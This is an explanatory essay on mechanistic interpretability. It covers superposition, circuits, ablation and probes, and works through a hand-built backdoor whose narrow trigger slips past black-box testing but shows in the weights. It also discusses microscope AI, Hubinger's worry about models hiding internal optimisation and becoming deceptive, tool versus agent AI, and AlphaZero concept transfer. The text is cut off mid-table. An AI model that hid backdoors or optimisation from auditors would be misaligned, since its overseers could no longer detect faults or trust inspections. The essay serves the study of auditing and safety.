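# Using a model's internals to build transparent replacements or to audit it

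## What understanding a network's internals means

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of learned numbers instead of rules that somebody wrote. Its developers choose an architecture and a training procedure, and training adjusts the numbers until the outputs are good. The trained network may translate, play chess or write code very well without its developers knowing the steps it takes from input to output. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to recover those steps from the trained network.

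Someone who knew how a network reached its answers could write a simpler program for the same job, one that other people can check, or search the original for faults before anyone relied on it. Whether either is possible depends on what "understanding" means. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines it practically, as knowledge of a network's mechanisms that lets people predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or reach some other practical goal. Most of the difficulty is in predicting behaviour on arbitrary inputs.

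### A network small enough to read

Take a network with two inputs, a and b, and one output:

y = b + ReLU(a − b)

ReLU (rectified linear unit) keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. The *weights* of this network are its fixed multipliers: +1 on a and −1 on b going into the ReLU unit, +1 on the unit's output, and +1 on the b that bypasses the unit. The *activations* are the numbers the network computes for a particular input. With a = 7 and b = 3, the unit's activation is 4 and the output is 3 + 4 = 7. If the inputs are swapped, a − b is −4, so the activation is 0 and the output is 7 + 0 = 7.

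So the network always returns the larger of its two inputs. If a is at least b, the output is b + (a − b) = a, and otherwise it is b + 0 = b. Anyone who has followed this proof can replace the network with max(a, b). *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum* (Myrisiotis, 2026) uses the same identity to build networks that find the largest of several numbers.

### Features, and why neurons hide them

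The single unit above has a plain meaning, because its activation is the amount by which a exceeds b. Researchers call a pattern in the activations that stands for something identifiable a *feature*. In a larger network, a feature might stand for a topic, a language or a curved edge in an image. Researchers have not settled on an exact definition. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) defines features as the units of representation that cannot be split into simpler independent factors, and it allows for features that match no human concept.

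A single neuron (a unit like the ReLU above) often carries more than one feature, so we can't read a network just by labelling each neuron with one feature. Bereska and Gavves give the example of a neuron that activates for pictures of both cats and cars. The leading explanation is *superposition*, in which several features share the same neurons, so the network can represent more features than it has neurons.

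As a toy example of sharing, suppose a network must store two features, p and q, in one number. It can store h = p − q and recover them as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). When p = 1 and q = 0, h is 1 and the network recovers both values exactly. When both are 1, h is 0 and the network recovers 0 for both. The scheme works well as long as p and q rarely occur together.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found that small networks can learn schemes of this kind in training. They trained a network to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as opposite pairs, much like p and q. At 90%, it stored all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. Sharing dimensions in this way causes interference,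 because one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours.

Elhage and colleagues add that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and in 2025 Sharkey and colleagues still considered it an open question whether superposition is a true account or merely a useful one. Either way, labelling neurons one at a time is a poor way to interpret a language model, so researchers train auxiliary networks called sparse autoencoders and transcoders to separate the features that share neurons.

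### Circuits, ablation and probes

A *circuit* is a set of connected parts that together carry out a task. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes one in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. The task is to supply the last word of sentences like "After Mary and John reached the shop, John handed a drink to", where the right word is "Mary". The model gives the right name a higher probability than the repeated name 99.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues traced most of this ability to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output.

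The evidence for such a story comes largely from *ablation*, which means overwriting part of a network and checking whether its behaviour changes. In the small network, setting the ReLU unit to zero leaves y = b. The answer for (7, 3) drops to 3, while the answer for (3, 7) stays at 7, so the unit seems to matter only when a is larger. But the result depends on which value replaces the original. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, since later parts of a network may depend on a component's usual level, and they used averages instead. For whole numbers drawn at random from 0 to 99, the average activation of the ReLU unit is about 16.7. With that value, the answer for (3, 7) becomes 23.7, and the unit seems to matter for both inputs.

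A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a concept from a network's activations. It takes less effort to use, but its results are easier to misread. A probe on the ReLU unit can predict perfectly whether a exceeds b, and the network does use that fact. A probe for whether a exceeds 50 would also beat guessing, because a large difference needs a large a, but no part of the network compares anything with 50. Sharkey and colleagues therefore treat a successful probe as a source of hypotheses, which an intervention such as ablation then has to confirm.

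### A planted fault and two kinds of access

Now suppose that somebody adds a term:

y = b + ReLU(a − b) + 10·ReLU(a − 99)

| a | b | ReLU(a − b) | ReLU(a − 99) | Output | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 99 | 0 | 99 | 0 | 99 | 99 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 1 | 110 | 100 |
| 100 | 200 | 0 | 1 | 210 | 200 |

The altered network gives the right answer for all 10,000 pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99. A tester with *black-box access*, who can only choose inputs and see outputs, could run every pair and find no errors. A tester with *white-box access*, who can examine the weights and activations, finds a second unit with a −99 going in and a multiplier of 10 coming out.

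A black-box tester could have caught this fault by trying 100, but a narrower trigger is much harder to find by testing. Suppose we replace ReLU(a − 99) with ReLU(a − 99) − 2·ReLU(a − 100) + ReLU(a − 101), which equals 1 when a is 100 and 0 for every other whole number. If a can take any of the 4.3 billion values of a 32-bit integer, random testing will almost never hit the trigger, yet it is about as easy to see in the weights as before. In real models, faults like this are called backdoors. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) lists them among the failures that black-box methods detect unreliably, because there are too many possible inputs to try them all and auditors must guess which ones are worth trying.

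*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need black-box evidence as a minimum, because it shows how the actual system behaves. People can misread weights, but an output of 110 for the inputs 100 and 0 needs no interpreting. The two kinds of access combine well, since a tester who sees the −99 in the weights knows which input to try. Wang and colleagues did something similar with GPT-2 small. They knew that its circuit relies on detecting the repeated name, so they wrote passages that repeated both names. The share of cases in which the model gave the wrong name a higher probability rose from 0.7% to 23%. They concede that, with enough effort, somebody could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

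### Learning, replacing and auditing

People who read a network's internals may want quite different things from it, and the amount they need to understand differs accordingly.

One aim is to learn from the model. A person can learn from the network that the larger of two numbers equals one of them plus the positive part of the difference, then use this fact elsewhere without running the network again. The microscope proposal extends this idea to predictive models in general. This aim requires only one correct and useful insight, and a person can learn this one from the network with the planted fault as well as from the clean network.

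Replacing the model requires more, because the substitute has to do everything that people rely on the original to do. Here max(a, b) does, and it also omits the planted fault, giving 100 where the altered network gives 110. That difference counts as an improvement only because everyone already agrees on what the network is supposed to do. If the network had set prices, and the extra term had been a real surcharge on large orders that it learned from the training data, max(a, b) would have lost something its users needed. Reading the weights cannot distinguish these two cases, so someone has to state what the system should do.

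In an audit, the auditor keeps the original model and judges whether it can be trusted. Finding cause for concern can be easy, since one suspicious unit is enough and the auditor need not know how the rest works. Showing that the model is trustworthy is far harder, because the auditor has to account for every part. Sharkey and colleagues made a similar distinction in 2025. They thought internal evaluations that flag worrying signs were probably feasible already, even with shallow descriptions of the parts. They thought a strong claim that a model contains no mechanism for deliberate misbehaviour would need substantial progress both in dividing networks into parts and in describing them.

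### Four tests for an explanation

Whatever the aim, an explanation's usefulness depends on four things: whether it is faithful to what the network computes, whether it is complete enough to answer the safety question at hand, whether a person or a proof checker can use it, and whether the result is competitive with running the original network.

A faithful explanation must match a network's internal computation as well as its outputs. The formula a + ReLU(b − a) also returns the larger of two numbers, so someone who explained the clean network that way would predict every output correctly but wrongly expect the unit inside to be active when b is larger. Larger networks can also use unexpected methods. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) that learned clock-style addition using a Fourier transform, a method researchers recognised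 only in retrospect.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) states the usual standard for a circuit, which is that researchers can ablate every connection outside it without changing the model's behaviour on the task. Few circuits fully meet this standard. One in GPT-2 small keeps 87% of the margin by which the model prefers the right name, but that is an average, and even a circuit that matches the model on average can be a poor guide to its behaviour on a single input. A circuit that outperforms the model also fails the standard. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that 79 heads keep about 60% of the intact model's margin, and that an enlarged set of 189 heads does better than the intact model, which means that the explanation still leaves out parts that were holding the model back.

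A faithful explanation may also be incomplete. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical circuits, either of which can produce the answer alone. Describing only one would fully account for the behaviour but miss half the mechanism. GPT-2 small contains something similar. When they disabled the heads that copy the name, performance fell by only 5% because backup heads took over. Their test for completeness therefore removes the same parts from the circuit and the whole model, then checks whether performance degrades similarly in both. The circuit appeared complete when they removed parts at random, but a deliberate search for bad cases found removals after which the two scores differed by up to 3.09, compared with the intact model's score of 3.56.

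Even a perfect score on that test covers only the inputs that researchers used. On whole numbers below 100 the planted unit never activates, so the description b + ReLU(a − b) passes the test for every possible removal and has no superfluous part, yet it omits the unit a safety auditor is looking for. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) observed a milder version of this problem in practice. They trained small transformers to match nested brackets and then simplified the models' internal representations, in one case down to four dimensions. On familiar bracket structures, the simplified model made the same prediction as the original nearly 100% of the time. On new structures, its predictions differed considerably from the original's, which were almost perfect, so an auditor who relied on it would have been too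 pessimistic about the real model. A different simplification did slightly better than the original on deeper nesting, which would have made the auditor too optimistic.

Making an account of a network more usable can make it less faithful and less complete. A full printout of a large model's weights is faithful and complete, but useless to a reader. A shorter account is easier to use, but *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) notes that smaller circuits tend to be less faithful.

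A proof suited to a computer checker may not suit a human reader. Before Myrisiotis, computer-assisted work had established that two layers of ReLU units can find the largest of up to twelve numbers. Myrisiotis gave a proof for six numbers that a reader can check by hand, and even that involves 39 separate terms. A machine-checked proof may serve safety just as well, but it guarantees only what its specification covers. For example, there is a valid proof that the altered network returns the larger input for whole numbers from 0 to 99, but that proof would not cover other inputs.

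Transparent replacements and audits must also compete with the alternatives. Replacing the small network with max(a, b) loses no speed or accuracy. But nobody has a one-line substitute for a language model, and people will keep using the opaque original if a clear replacement runs slowly or answers badly. Audits compete with testing, which can take less work than reading weights, and trying a = 100 would have exposed the simpler planted fault that way. Sharkey and colleagues' highest standard for interpretability tools is a fair comparison with such alternatives on real tasks that were not chosen to favor the method. When they wrote, few studies had attempted this, and the tools had not proved consistently useful in those that had.

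## Microscope AI: learning from a model without letting it act

A person can learn something true from a network with a planted fault, as long as they study its internals rather than rely on its answers. Under microscope AI, a general plan based on this idea, developers would train a powerful predictive model and read out what it has learned about the world. People would then decide how to use that knowledge.

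Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI, was the best-known advocate of microscope AI, and Nick Cammarata coined the name. Evan Hubinger described the plan in 2019 in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, warning that the post was his own interpretation of Olah's views. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) Hubinger lists four ways Olah thought interpretability could help, from most to least important: auditing models before release, designing models deliberately, giving models feedback on how they reach their answers, and using models as microscopes. Olah's team was already practising audits on networks in which a colleague had hidden a fault.

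### Reading the model instead of asking it

In this debate, an *agent* is an AI system that takes actions in the world by itself. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, which rewards actions for their results. Olah complained that safety researchers talked a lot about avoiding races to the bottom but had accepted that somebody must build agents.

He explained the alternative with Google Translate. People put in a sentence and get a translation. To produce good translations, the model must have learned a great deal about how languages work, but its users don't see this knowledge. A microscope would be an interface to it. Suppose a linguist wants to know whether two languages mark politeness in similar ways. With Google Translate, she has to translate many sentences and guess at a rule from the results, whereas a microscope would let her look up how the model represents politeness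 in each language.

The plan depends on a trained model containing information about its data. In an earlier essay, Olah compared a neural network to a telescope, which teaches people a little about telescopes and much more about the stars. He added that a scratch on the lens is highly visible. Flaws in a network are not always so easy to see, as with the fault that might have been a surcharge. Anyone who finds a surprising pattern in a model therefore has to check it against real-world evidence before acting on it.

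The proposal specifies a predictor for safety during training and use, although people could study a trained agent's internals in the same way. An agent has to model the consequences of its outputs even to vacuum a floor, and a system that models how its outputs affect people could produce outputs that mislead them. A predictor has less need to model the consequences of its outputs, but it's unclear whether it can avoid doing so entirely, and this is one of the proposal's main difficulties.

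### Hubinger's assessment

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, reduced the plan to two steps. First, developers train a predictive model on data they want to understand, and use interpretability tools to verify that it performs no optimisation, meaning that it doesn't search among possible actions or plans for the one that scores best on some objective. Second, they use the same tools to find out what the model learned, and people use that knowledge to make decisions.

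Hubinger judged every proposal in the paper on four points. One is *outer alignment*, which is whether people would want a model that perfectly met its training objective. He thinks microscope AI probably fails here, because of Paul Christiano's argument about the "universal prior", an idealised prediction method that treats every possible computer program as a candidate explanation of the data and gives shorter programs more weight. Christiano argued that some short programs might simulate whole worlds containing intelligent beings, who could predict our data accurately for a while in order to influence us through later predictions. Hubinger does not consider this fatal, because no computer can run the universal prior, approximations to it could be completely fine, and the check for optimisation would catch the problem if the check works.

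*Inner alignment* is the question of whether training produces a model that pursues the intended objective. The usual worry is that the model becomes an optimiser for something else and hides it. Microscope AI avoids much of this worry because developers stop if they find any optimiser inside the model, so they do not have to work out what it is aiming at. But this requires a workable distinction between optimising and merely modelling the world, and tools that can detect the difference before the model becomes deceptive. Hubinger regards how to draw that distinction as an open question even in theory.

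### Why a good world model may contain a search

Suppose a model has learned the driving times between four towns: 20 minutes from A to B, 30 from B to D, 25 from A to C, and 15 from C to D. Finding the time from A to C requires only a stored number, but finding the best route from A to D requires comparing 50 minutes through B with 40 through C. This comparison is a very small search over actions, and finding routes on a real road map requires a much larger one.

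A model trained only to predict can still use search. For example, the data might record the turns of drivers who know the roads well. One day, roadworks add 20 minutes between C and D, so the route through C now takes 60 minutes and drivers switch to B. A model that works out the fastest route will predict the switch, unlike one that memorised past turns. So if the data include the behaviour of people who plan, a model can lower its prediction error by planning too.

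More generally, Hubinger thinks a model that can answer queries such as "what is the best action for agent A to take in state x" quite likely runs some sort of optimisation. He sees three options: rule out such queries, ensure the model estimates the answers without optimising, or make the queries safe some other way. In the example, ruling them out leaves a microscope that reports driving times, and people find the routes themselves. Estimating without optimising would mean something like the memorised turns, which fail when conditions change.

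Safety researchers fear optimisation aimed at the world outside the model, including the people who inspect it. A route-finder is harmless because it doesn't do this. But Hubinger's rule is to stop at anything that looks like optimisation, and applying it strictly would also exclude the route-finder. If every good model of human behaviour contains some planning, the rule leaves very little to study.

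There is some evidence that models trained only to predict can acquire agent-like abilities. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern says he thought the danger of planners inside non-acting systems was mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained only to predict text, could imitate agents. This does not show that GPT-3 was dangerous, because imitating an agent on request is not the same as pursuing a goal. But it does make it harder to assume that a model trained to predict will not also learn to optimise.

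The tools for this check are not yet available either. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) treats making credible claims that a model contains no dangerous mechanisms as a largely unsolved problem, even when the weights are public. Hubinger's first step requires a particularly demanding claim of this kind, because it has to cover all optimisation, not just one known type of fault.

### Where informed people could be enough

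Hubinger's other two points concern the resources the method requires and how useful it is. *Training competitiveness* means that a team with a reasonable lead could use the method without losing that lead. In 2020, he was already convinced by GPT-2 that training powerful predictors would be competitive. He did not know how many resources it would take to extract what they had learned, and thought this would depend on the tools available.

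*Performance competitiveness* is whether microscope AI could do the jobs people want advanced AI to do, and Hubinger calls it perhaps the biggest question mark. A microscope is unlikely to help with fine motor control, because understanding how to grip a cup does not move a robot's hand. Nor would it help with large volumes of small decisions, because hiring people to make them all would cost too much. He is more optimistic about small numbers of important decisions. If AGI is mainly used for high-level work, a better-informed person might decide well enough, and customers might pay extra for a human decision-maker who can negotiate with other people. People could also use what they learn from the model to build other systems safely.

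His two examples of high-level work are running a company and doing AI research. Microscope AI seems to suit the first better. A chief executive who takes an extra week to decide on a merger loses little, but a research project involves many small choices about code and experiments, and people using microscope AI would have to make all of them themselves.

### Olah's curve and the Linux kernel

Whether anyone can read a very capable model depends on how interpretability changes as models improve. Olah drew a conjectured curve in which interpretability starts high, dips, rises again and finally falls. Very simple models are easy to read. A linear regression, for example, is just a list of coefficients. Somewhat larger models are confusing, Olah suggests, because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and use muddled substitutes. As capacity grows, the concepts become crisper.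 He had found InceptionV1, an image classifier, more interpretable than the older and weaker AlexNet. He expected this trend to continue until roughly human-level performance. Beyond that, he expected models to use concepts that are still crisp but increasingly alien to people.

One pair of image classifiers is weak evidence for a curve that extends to AGI. The final decline also matters more to microscope AI than to auditing, because people can learn the most from a model when it has concepts they lack. Hubinger suspected that the decline comes from assuming an unaided human reader. He thought that with an "amplified" overseer, a person assisted by AI, interpretability might keep rising or at least level off.

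Olah hoped to turn a trained network into code that people can read, the reverse of what a compiler does when it turns source code into instructions for a machine. He accepted that the code might be as large as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, but it would be faithful to the network and people would be able to understand it. Much other interpretability work only approximates what a network does in particular cases. Olah was confident his approach could work because he had found meaningful features wherever he looked hard enough, and he was willing to inspect every neuron if necessary.

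Even so, Olah agreed that microscopes are unlikely to be competitive, and he was mostly betting on the other uses of interpretability. He had not entirely given up hope that machine learning researchers might turn away from agents and towards understanding. Hubinger's post adds a second scenario, in which interpretability tools are very good and the largest AI coalition has a strong lead. That coalition could stay with microscopes for quite some time, perhaps long enough to work out how to align agents, which may still come afterwards.

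### Agents against tools

Much of Olah's pessimism comes from Gwern's essay, with which he mostly agreed. In it, Gwern argues against "tool AI", a system that informs people and leaves the acting to them. He quotes a definition by Holden Karnofsky in which a tool calculates which action would maximise some quantity and then displays the result, as Google Maps does with routes. That calculation is an optimisation, so Hubinger's microscope would have to do without it. Microscope AI gives up more than tool AI does, and most of Gwern's objections to tools apply to it more strongly.

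His economic argument is that relying on people slows a system down. If a human supervisor accounts for half the time a trading system needs for each decision, speeding up everything else can never make the system more than twice as fast. If people take up a fraction h of the time, faster machinery can speed up the system by a factor of at most 1/h. Microscope AI makes h large by design, since people have to read, understand and decide.

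People can also make the results worse. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which human players compete with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, people mostly picked among the programs' suggestions. From around 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. These players were approving suggestions, whereas with a microscope they would learn the reasons behind good moves. Even so, a grandmaster who has learned a few new ideas still loses to the program.

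Gwern argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools as well as faster. An agent can act as a tool by choosing only to communicate, so the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool. This argument assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful, and it allows for a tie. The stronger claim, that agents will outperform tools, rests on examples in which a system learns better by choosing its data. A clinical trial that adapts as results come in can reach an answer with a fraction of the patients, and a network that selects its own training examples can learn more from fewer of them.

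The best reply to this is that predictive training on fixed data may supply most of the intelligence in modern systems, including the ones that act. If so, researchers using a microscope could study the same large predictor that others put inside their agents, and they would give up little knowledge by not letting it act. This reply doesn't answer the economic argument, though. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, from the If Anyone Builds It website, points out that AI companies are trying to make their systems agentic because their users want it. An older post, *Tools want to become agents*, observes that a tool AI is the most powerful resource its owner has, so the best plan for almost any goal may involve letting it act. A microscope might even speed up the shift to agents, because people who learn a lot from it could reach the same conclusion on their own.

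### Networks larger than anyone's understanding

Another objection is that attempts to read a model's internals will fail. Charlie Steiner argued that anyone planning to reverse-engineer networks into fine-grained pseudocode should keep their ambitions very modest. Networks "leak", because many parts connect weakly to many others in ways that matter for performance. A useful network is also larger than anyone's model of it, and it uses at least some of the extra capacity. Researchers can explain how InceptionV1 detects curves. They might go on to explain how it detects fur textures and nose shapes, and end up with a plausible diagram of how it tells dogs from cats. But if they used the diagram to swap the network's perception of the two animals, Steiner expects that the swap would be brittle, because information would get through by routes the diagram omits.

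*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* argues that language models are hard to understand because their subject matter is complicated. Language can describe anything that exists or could exist, so any system that predicts it well will have complicated representations, and a different design with the same ability would be no simpler. The decompiled kernel might therefore be a faithful program that is still too large for people to use.

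One response is to use a model checker, a program that tries to prove that a system has some precisely stated property. It works on the entire network, including the weak connections that no person can interpret, and if it succeeds, the property holds for the real network. People need to understand only the program that verifies the proof, not the whole network. In principle this answers Steiner, but in 2025 Sharkey and colleagues judged that interpretability was far from able to support formal verification of nontrivial properties in large, general systems. For microscope AI, someone would also have to define "performs no optimisation" precisely enough to prove it, which returns to Hubinger's open question. And a proof that a network is safe does not show what the network knows, so it could replace the checking step but not the reading step.

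Another response is to keep the reading step and accept that it loses information. People act only on what they can fully understand from the model and discard the rest. The network can be larger than human understanding, as long as the part people understand is enough for their purpose. This seems plausible for scientific knowledge, where a short law can cover many observations. It is much less plausible for skilled action. In Go, for example, the rules are simple, but the best way to play can be far better than anything people understand. Discarding information also hurts competitiveness, since a rival can run the whole network and use everything in it.

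### Segerie's critique

In 2023, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie criticized the case for interpretability more broadly in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. He claims that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. He also asks what the end product of interpretability research would look like, finds no clear answer, and discusses microscope AI as one candidate. He says he erred on the side of making his claims too strong.

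Several of Segerie's arguments apply directly to Olah's picture. He thinks a version of GPT-4 in modular, annotated C++ code would be too dangerous to have, because programmers could optimise it in many new ways and perhaps start a process of self-improvement. Olah conceded that interpretability would probably speed up AI progress, but was willing to bet that the benefits would be larger. However, his bet was mainly about using understanding to design better models, and a complete, editable copy of a frontier model's abilities is a more extreme case.

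Segerie also doubts that inspecting a network's features one at a time can show that it is safe. A feature that responds to guns may belong to a dangerous system or to one that detects dangerous guns. A system can be deceptive even if no single part of it is, and optimisation may likewise lie in how the parts work together, so an inspector could approve every feature and still miss either one. Inspecting every neuron, as Olah proposed, would not even produce a full list of features, because of superposition.

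As evidence, he cites how little the best explanations of the time covered. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small explains why the model ranks "Mary" above "John", but not why those two names are the candidates. In a model with only two layers, researchers had to refine their hypothesis four times before it accounted for 86% of the performance they were trying to explain. These results are good reason to doubt that researchers were close to a complete reading of a model in 2023. They are weaker evidence against microscope AI in its modest form, which needs correct insights but not a complete account.

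Richard Ngo, commenting under Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's post, called this the wrong type of reasoning about novel research, because breakthroughs open up possibilities that are hard to imagine beforehand. That is a good argument for funding the research, but not for relying on microscope AI before a breakthrough comes. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* concedes that Segerie has three valid general reasons for doubt and tries to answer each. It takes him to claim that interpretability fails to improve safety noticeably in the vast majority of possible futures, so a critic of that claim has to show only that it helps in some plausible ones. Even if microscope AI helps in some of those futures, it could still be a poor plan to depend on.

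### What became of the proposal

By 2025 the term was being used more loosely. Sharkey and colleagues apply "microscope AI" to any work that trains a network on a data set and then interprets the network to discover something about the data. Their definition leaves out Hubinger's check for optimisation. They argue for the approach on scientific grounds, because the usual statistical methods tend to assume linear relationships and cannot handle huge data sets that mix images, text and measurements, whereas neural networks can.

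Some researchers count several results as early versions of microscope AI. One team took new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a game-playing program, and taught them to grandmasters. Others interpreted image models to learn which facial features in mugshots affect judges' decisions, or which visible features of immune cells predict the proteins they express. Another project used a language model to turn psychology articles into a graph of causes and effects, then generated hypotheses from the graph. Not all of these fit the original proposal well. AlphaZero chooses moves in order to win, so it would fail Hubinger's first step. The psychology project seems to use the language model's output more than its internals, which makes it closer to Google Translate than to the microscope.

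The review's main criticism is that most scientists cannot use the method, because few have expertise in machine learning and interpretability as well as enough knowledge of their field to recognise that a pattern is new and important. It suggests that wider adoption and automation could help. It also calls for better evidence across interpretability research that explanations capture causes and not just correlations, which matters a great deal to anyone who intends to act on the explanations.

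In 2026, researchers were still trying to learn science from models, but they were much less interested in microscope AI as a way to avoid agents. A passage in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* on "learning from superhuman models" presents interpretability as a way to transfer knowledge from machines to people, and cites the AlphaZero work. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the field in *Understanding AI from the Inside* to ask whether understanding models makes them safer. Microscope AI is not among the six research orientations they describe.

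*Glyph* (2026) is a recent example from medicine. It extracts concepts from clinical data and looks for ones associated with future disease. An automated method interprets these concepts, and the researchers accept an interpretation if it reaches at least 75% accuracy in a discrimination test. One concept derived from medical images, labelled I76, did not pass. Yet it was among the 1% of imaging concepts most closely related to a wide range of laboratory concepts, including ones for inflammation, cholesterol and albumin. I76 may be a small example of the alien concepts at the far end of Olah's curve or a by-product of how the images were collected, and a doctor has no good way to tell which without an interpretation.

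Automation has also advanced. *Mechanist* (2026) presents an AI system that investigates other models by itself, using a library of 32 analysis methods, and reports that the system can reveal how those models represent knowledge about the world. Such a system could supply some of the expertise that most scientists lack. But it is an agent, because it chooses and runs its own experiments, and people who rely on its findings must again trust an AI's output unless they can check the interpretation themselves.

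## Chess concepts taken from AlphaZero and taught to grandmasters

DeepMind trained AlphaZero by having it play chess against itself, without any human games. Its neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the result. A tree search uses the network to explore many continuations before each move. AlphaZero plays far better than any person, so its network may contain ideas that no person has had. If researchers can find such an idea and teach it to people, that would support the modest form of microscope AI.

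In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach four of the world's strongest players chess concepts taken from AlphaZero. Their earlier version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), includes some details of the experiment that the journal article leaves out.

### Human concepts in the same network

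McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, had already looked for familiar chess concepts in AlphaZero's neural network, without its search. They programmed 116 concepts, such as whether a player still has both bishops, and added components of the scoring function in Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine. They trained a linear probe for each concept on up to 100,000 positions from human games. Many concepts became predictable as AlphaZero trained, and the probes' predictions often improved sharply after about 32,000 of its million training steps.

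A probe like this can find only concepts that somebody has already defined. But Stockfish's scores for threats and material became harder to predict from parts of the network late in training, while AlphaZero was still getting stronger. Perhaps the network had developed its own way of weighing threats and material, which the probes can't identify.

### From two lines of play to a concept vector

Schut and colleagues wanted a method that needs no human labels. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge and represent it as a *concept vector*, a direction in the activations of one layer. To measure how strongly a concept is present in a position, they multiply each activation by the matching entry of the vector and add up the results.

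AlphaZero's search supplies the examples. From a given position, it produces a line of play that AlphaZero prefers and others that it rates lower. If a plan lies behind the preferred line, the concept that motivates the plan should be more strongly present there. So the researchers look for a vector v that satisfies

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the layer's activations at step t of the better and worse lines. Of all the vectors that fit, they take the one whose entries add up to the smallest total, ignoring signs. This tends to set most entries to zero. (A vector of nothing but zeros also satisfies the inequalities, so a working version has to demand some minimum gap or exclude it in another way.)

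Suppose a layer has three activations. After one move, they are (4, 6, 1) in the better line and (5, 3, 1) in the worse line. After two moves, they are (3, 7, 2) and (3, 4, 5). Only the middle number is higher in the better line both times. If we require a gap of at least 3, the smallest solution is v = (0, 1, 0).

Some plans work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, and for these the researchers reverse the inequality. They skip pairs of lines that the search rates about equally, since the choice between them may be arbitrary. They also add worse lines that branch off from the better line after one or more moves, which rules out more vectors that fit by accident.

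To find advanced concepts, the researchers used positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher on Elo, the standard measure of playing strength, so it should score about 61% against the other. To choose which layers to search, the researchers ran 17,184 positions through the network and counted the independent directions that the activations covered. In layer 19, human games covered 7,857 directions and AlphaZero's games covered 8,269. AlphaZero's games also covered more directions in layer 23, but by a smaller margin. They had no such advantage in the input positions (728 against 730), so the difference arises inside the network. This is a reason to search those two layers, but an extra direction may not correspond to a useful idea.

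### Filtering for concepts that are teachable and new

Layer 19 has 16,384 activations, so it is easy to find a vector that separates two lines of play but has no meaning in other positions. The researchers therefore tested whether each concept could help another network.

For each vector, they collected *prototypes*, which are other positions where the vector separates AlphaZero's preferred line from a worse one. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero saved during training. They chose the latest one that agreed with the finished network on the best move in fewer than 20% of the test prototypes, so it could play chess but apparently lacked the concept. They trained the student to match the finished network's move probabilities on some prototypes and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

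The students that learned from prototypes improved much more than the comparison students. After 50 passes through a small set, they matched a level that took AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 training iterations of self-play to reach. But they also did better on random positions, so some of what they learned must have been general chess skill, and the prototypes may simply have been better teaching material. This stage, including the rule for choosing a student, removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

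The next filter removed concepts already present in human play. The researchers tried to rebuild each vector from the main directions in the activations for human games, and then from those for AlphaZero's games. They kept the vector only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error however many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original ones.

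Novelty in this sense describes games as AlphaZero's network represents them, and may not reflect what grandmasters know. A grandmaster may know an idea but rarely play it, because opponents don't allow it or because it is too risky under time pressure. Schut and colleagues count a concept as new even if it is closely related to familiar ones, such as sacrificing material, as long as it applies them in unfamiliar kinds of position.

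### The grandmaster experiment

The four participants held, or had held, world championship titles. The journal article does not name them, but Lichess' blog post on the study, *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, identifies them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Kramnik was also a researcher on the 2022 probing study.

Each player worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase, for a total of 36 to 48 puzzles counting repeats. In Phase 1, they chose a move for each puzzle and explained their thinking. In Phase 2, they saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's continuations. In Phase 3, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. A correct move with the wrong reasoning counted as a wrong answer. The researchers split the puzzles between Phases 1 and 3 at random. They never told the players which concept a puzzle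 belonged to, and never described the concepts in words. According to the preprint, the players worked at home and had two hours for Phase 1, one for Phase 2 and two for Phase 3.

| Grandmaster | Solved in Phase 1 | Solved in Phase 3 | Published gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0/12 | 5/12 | 42 points |
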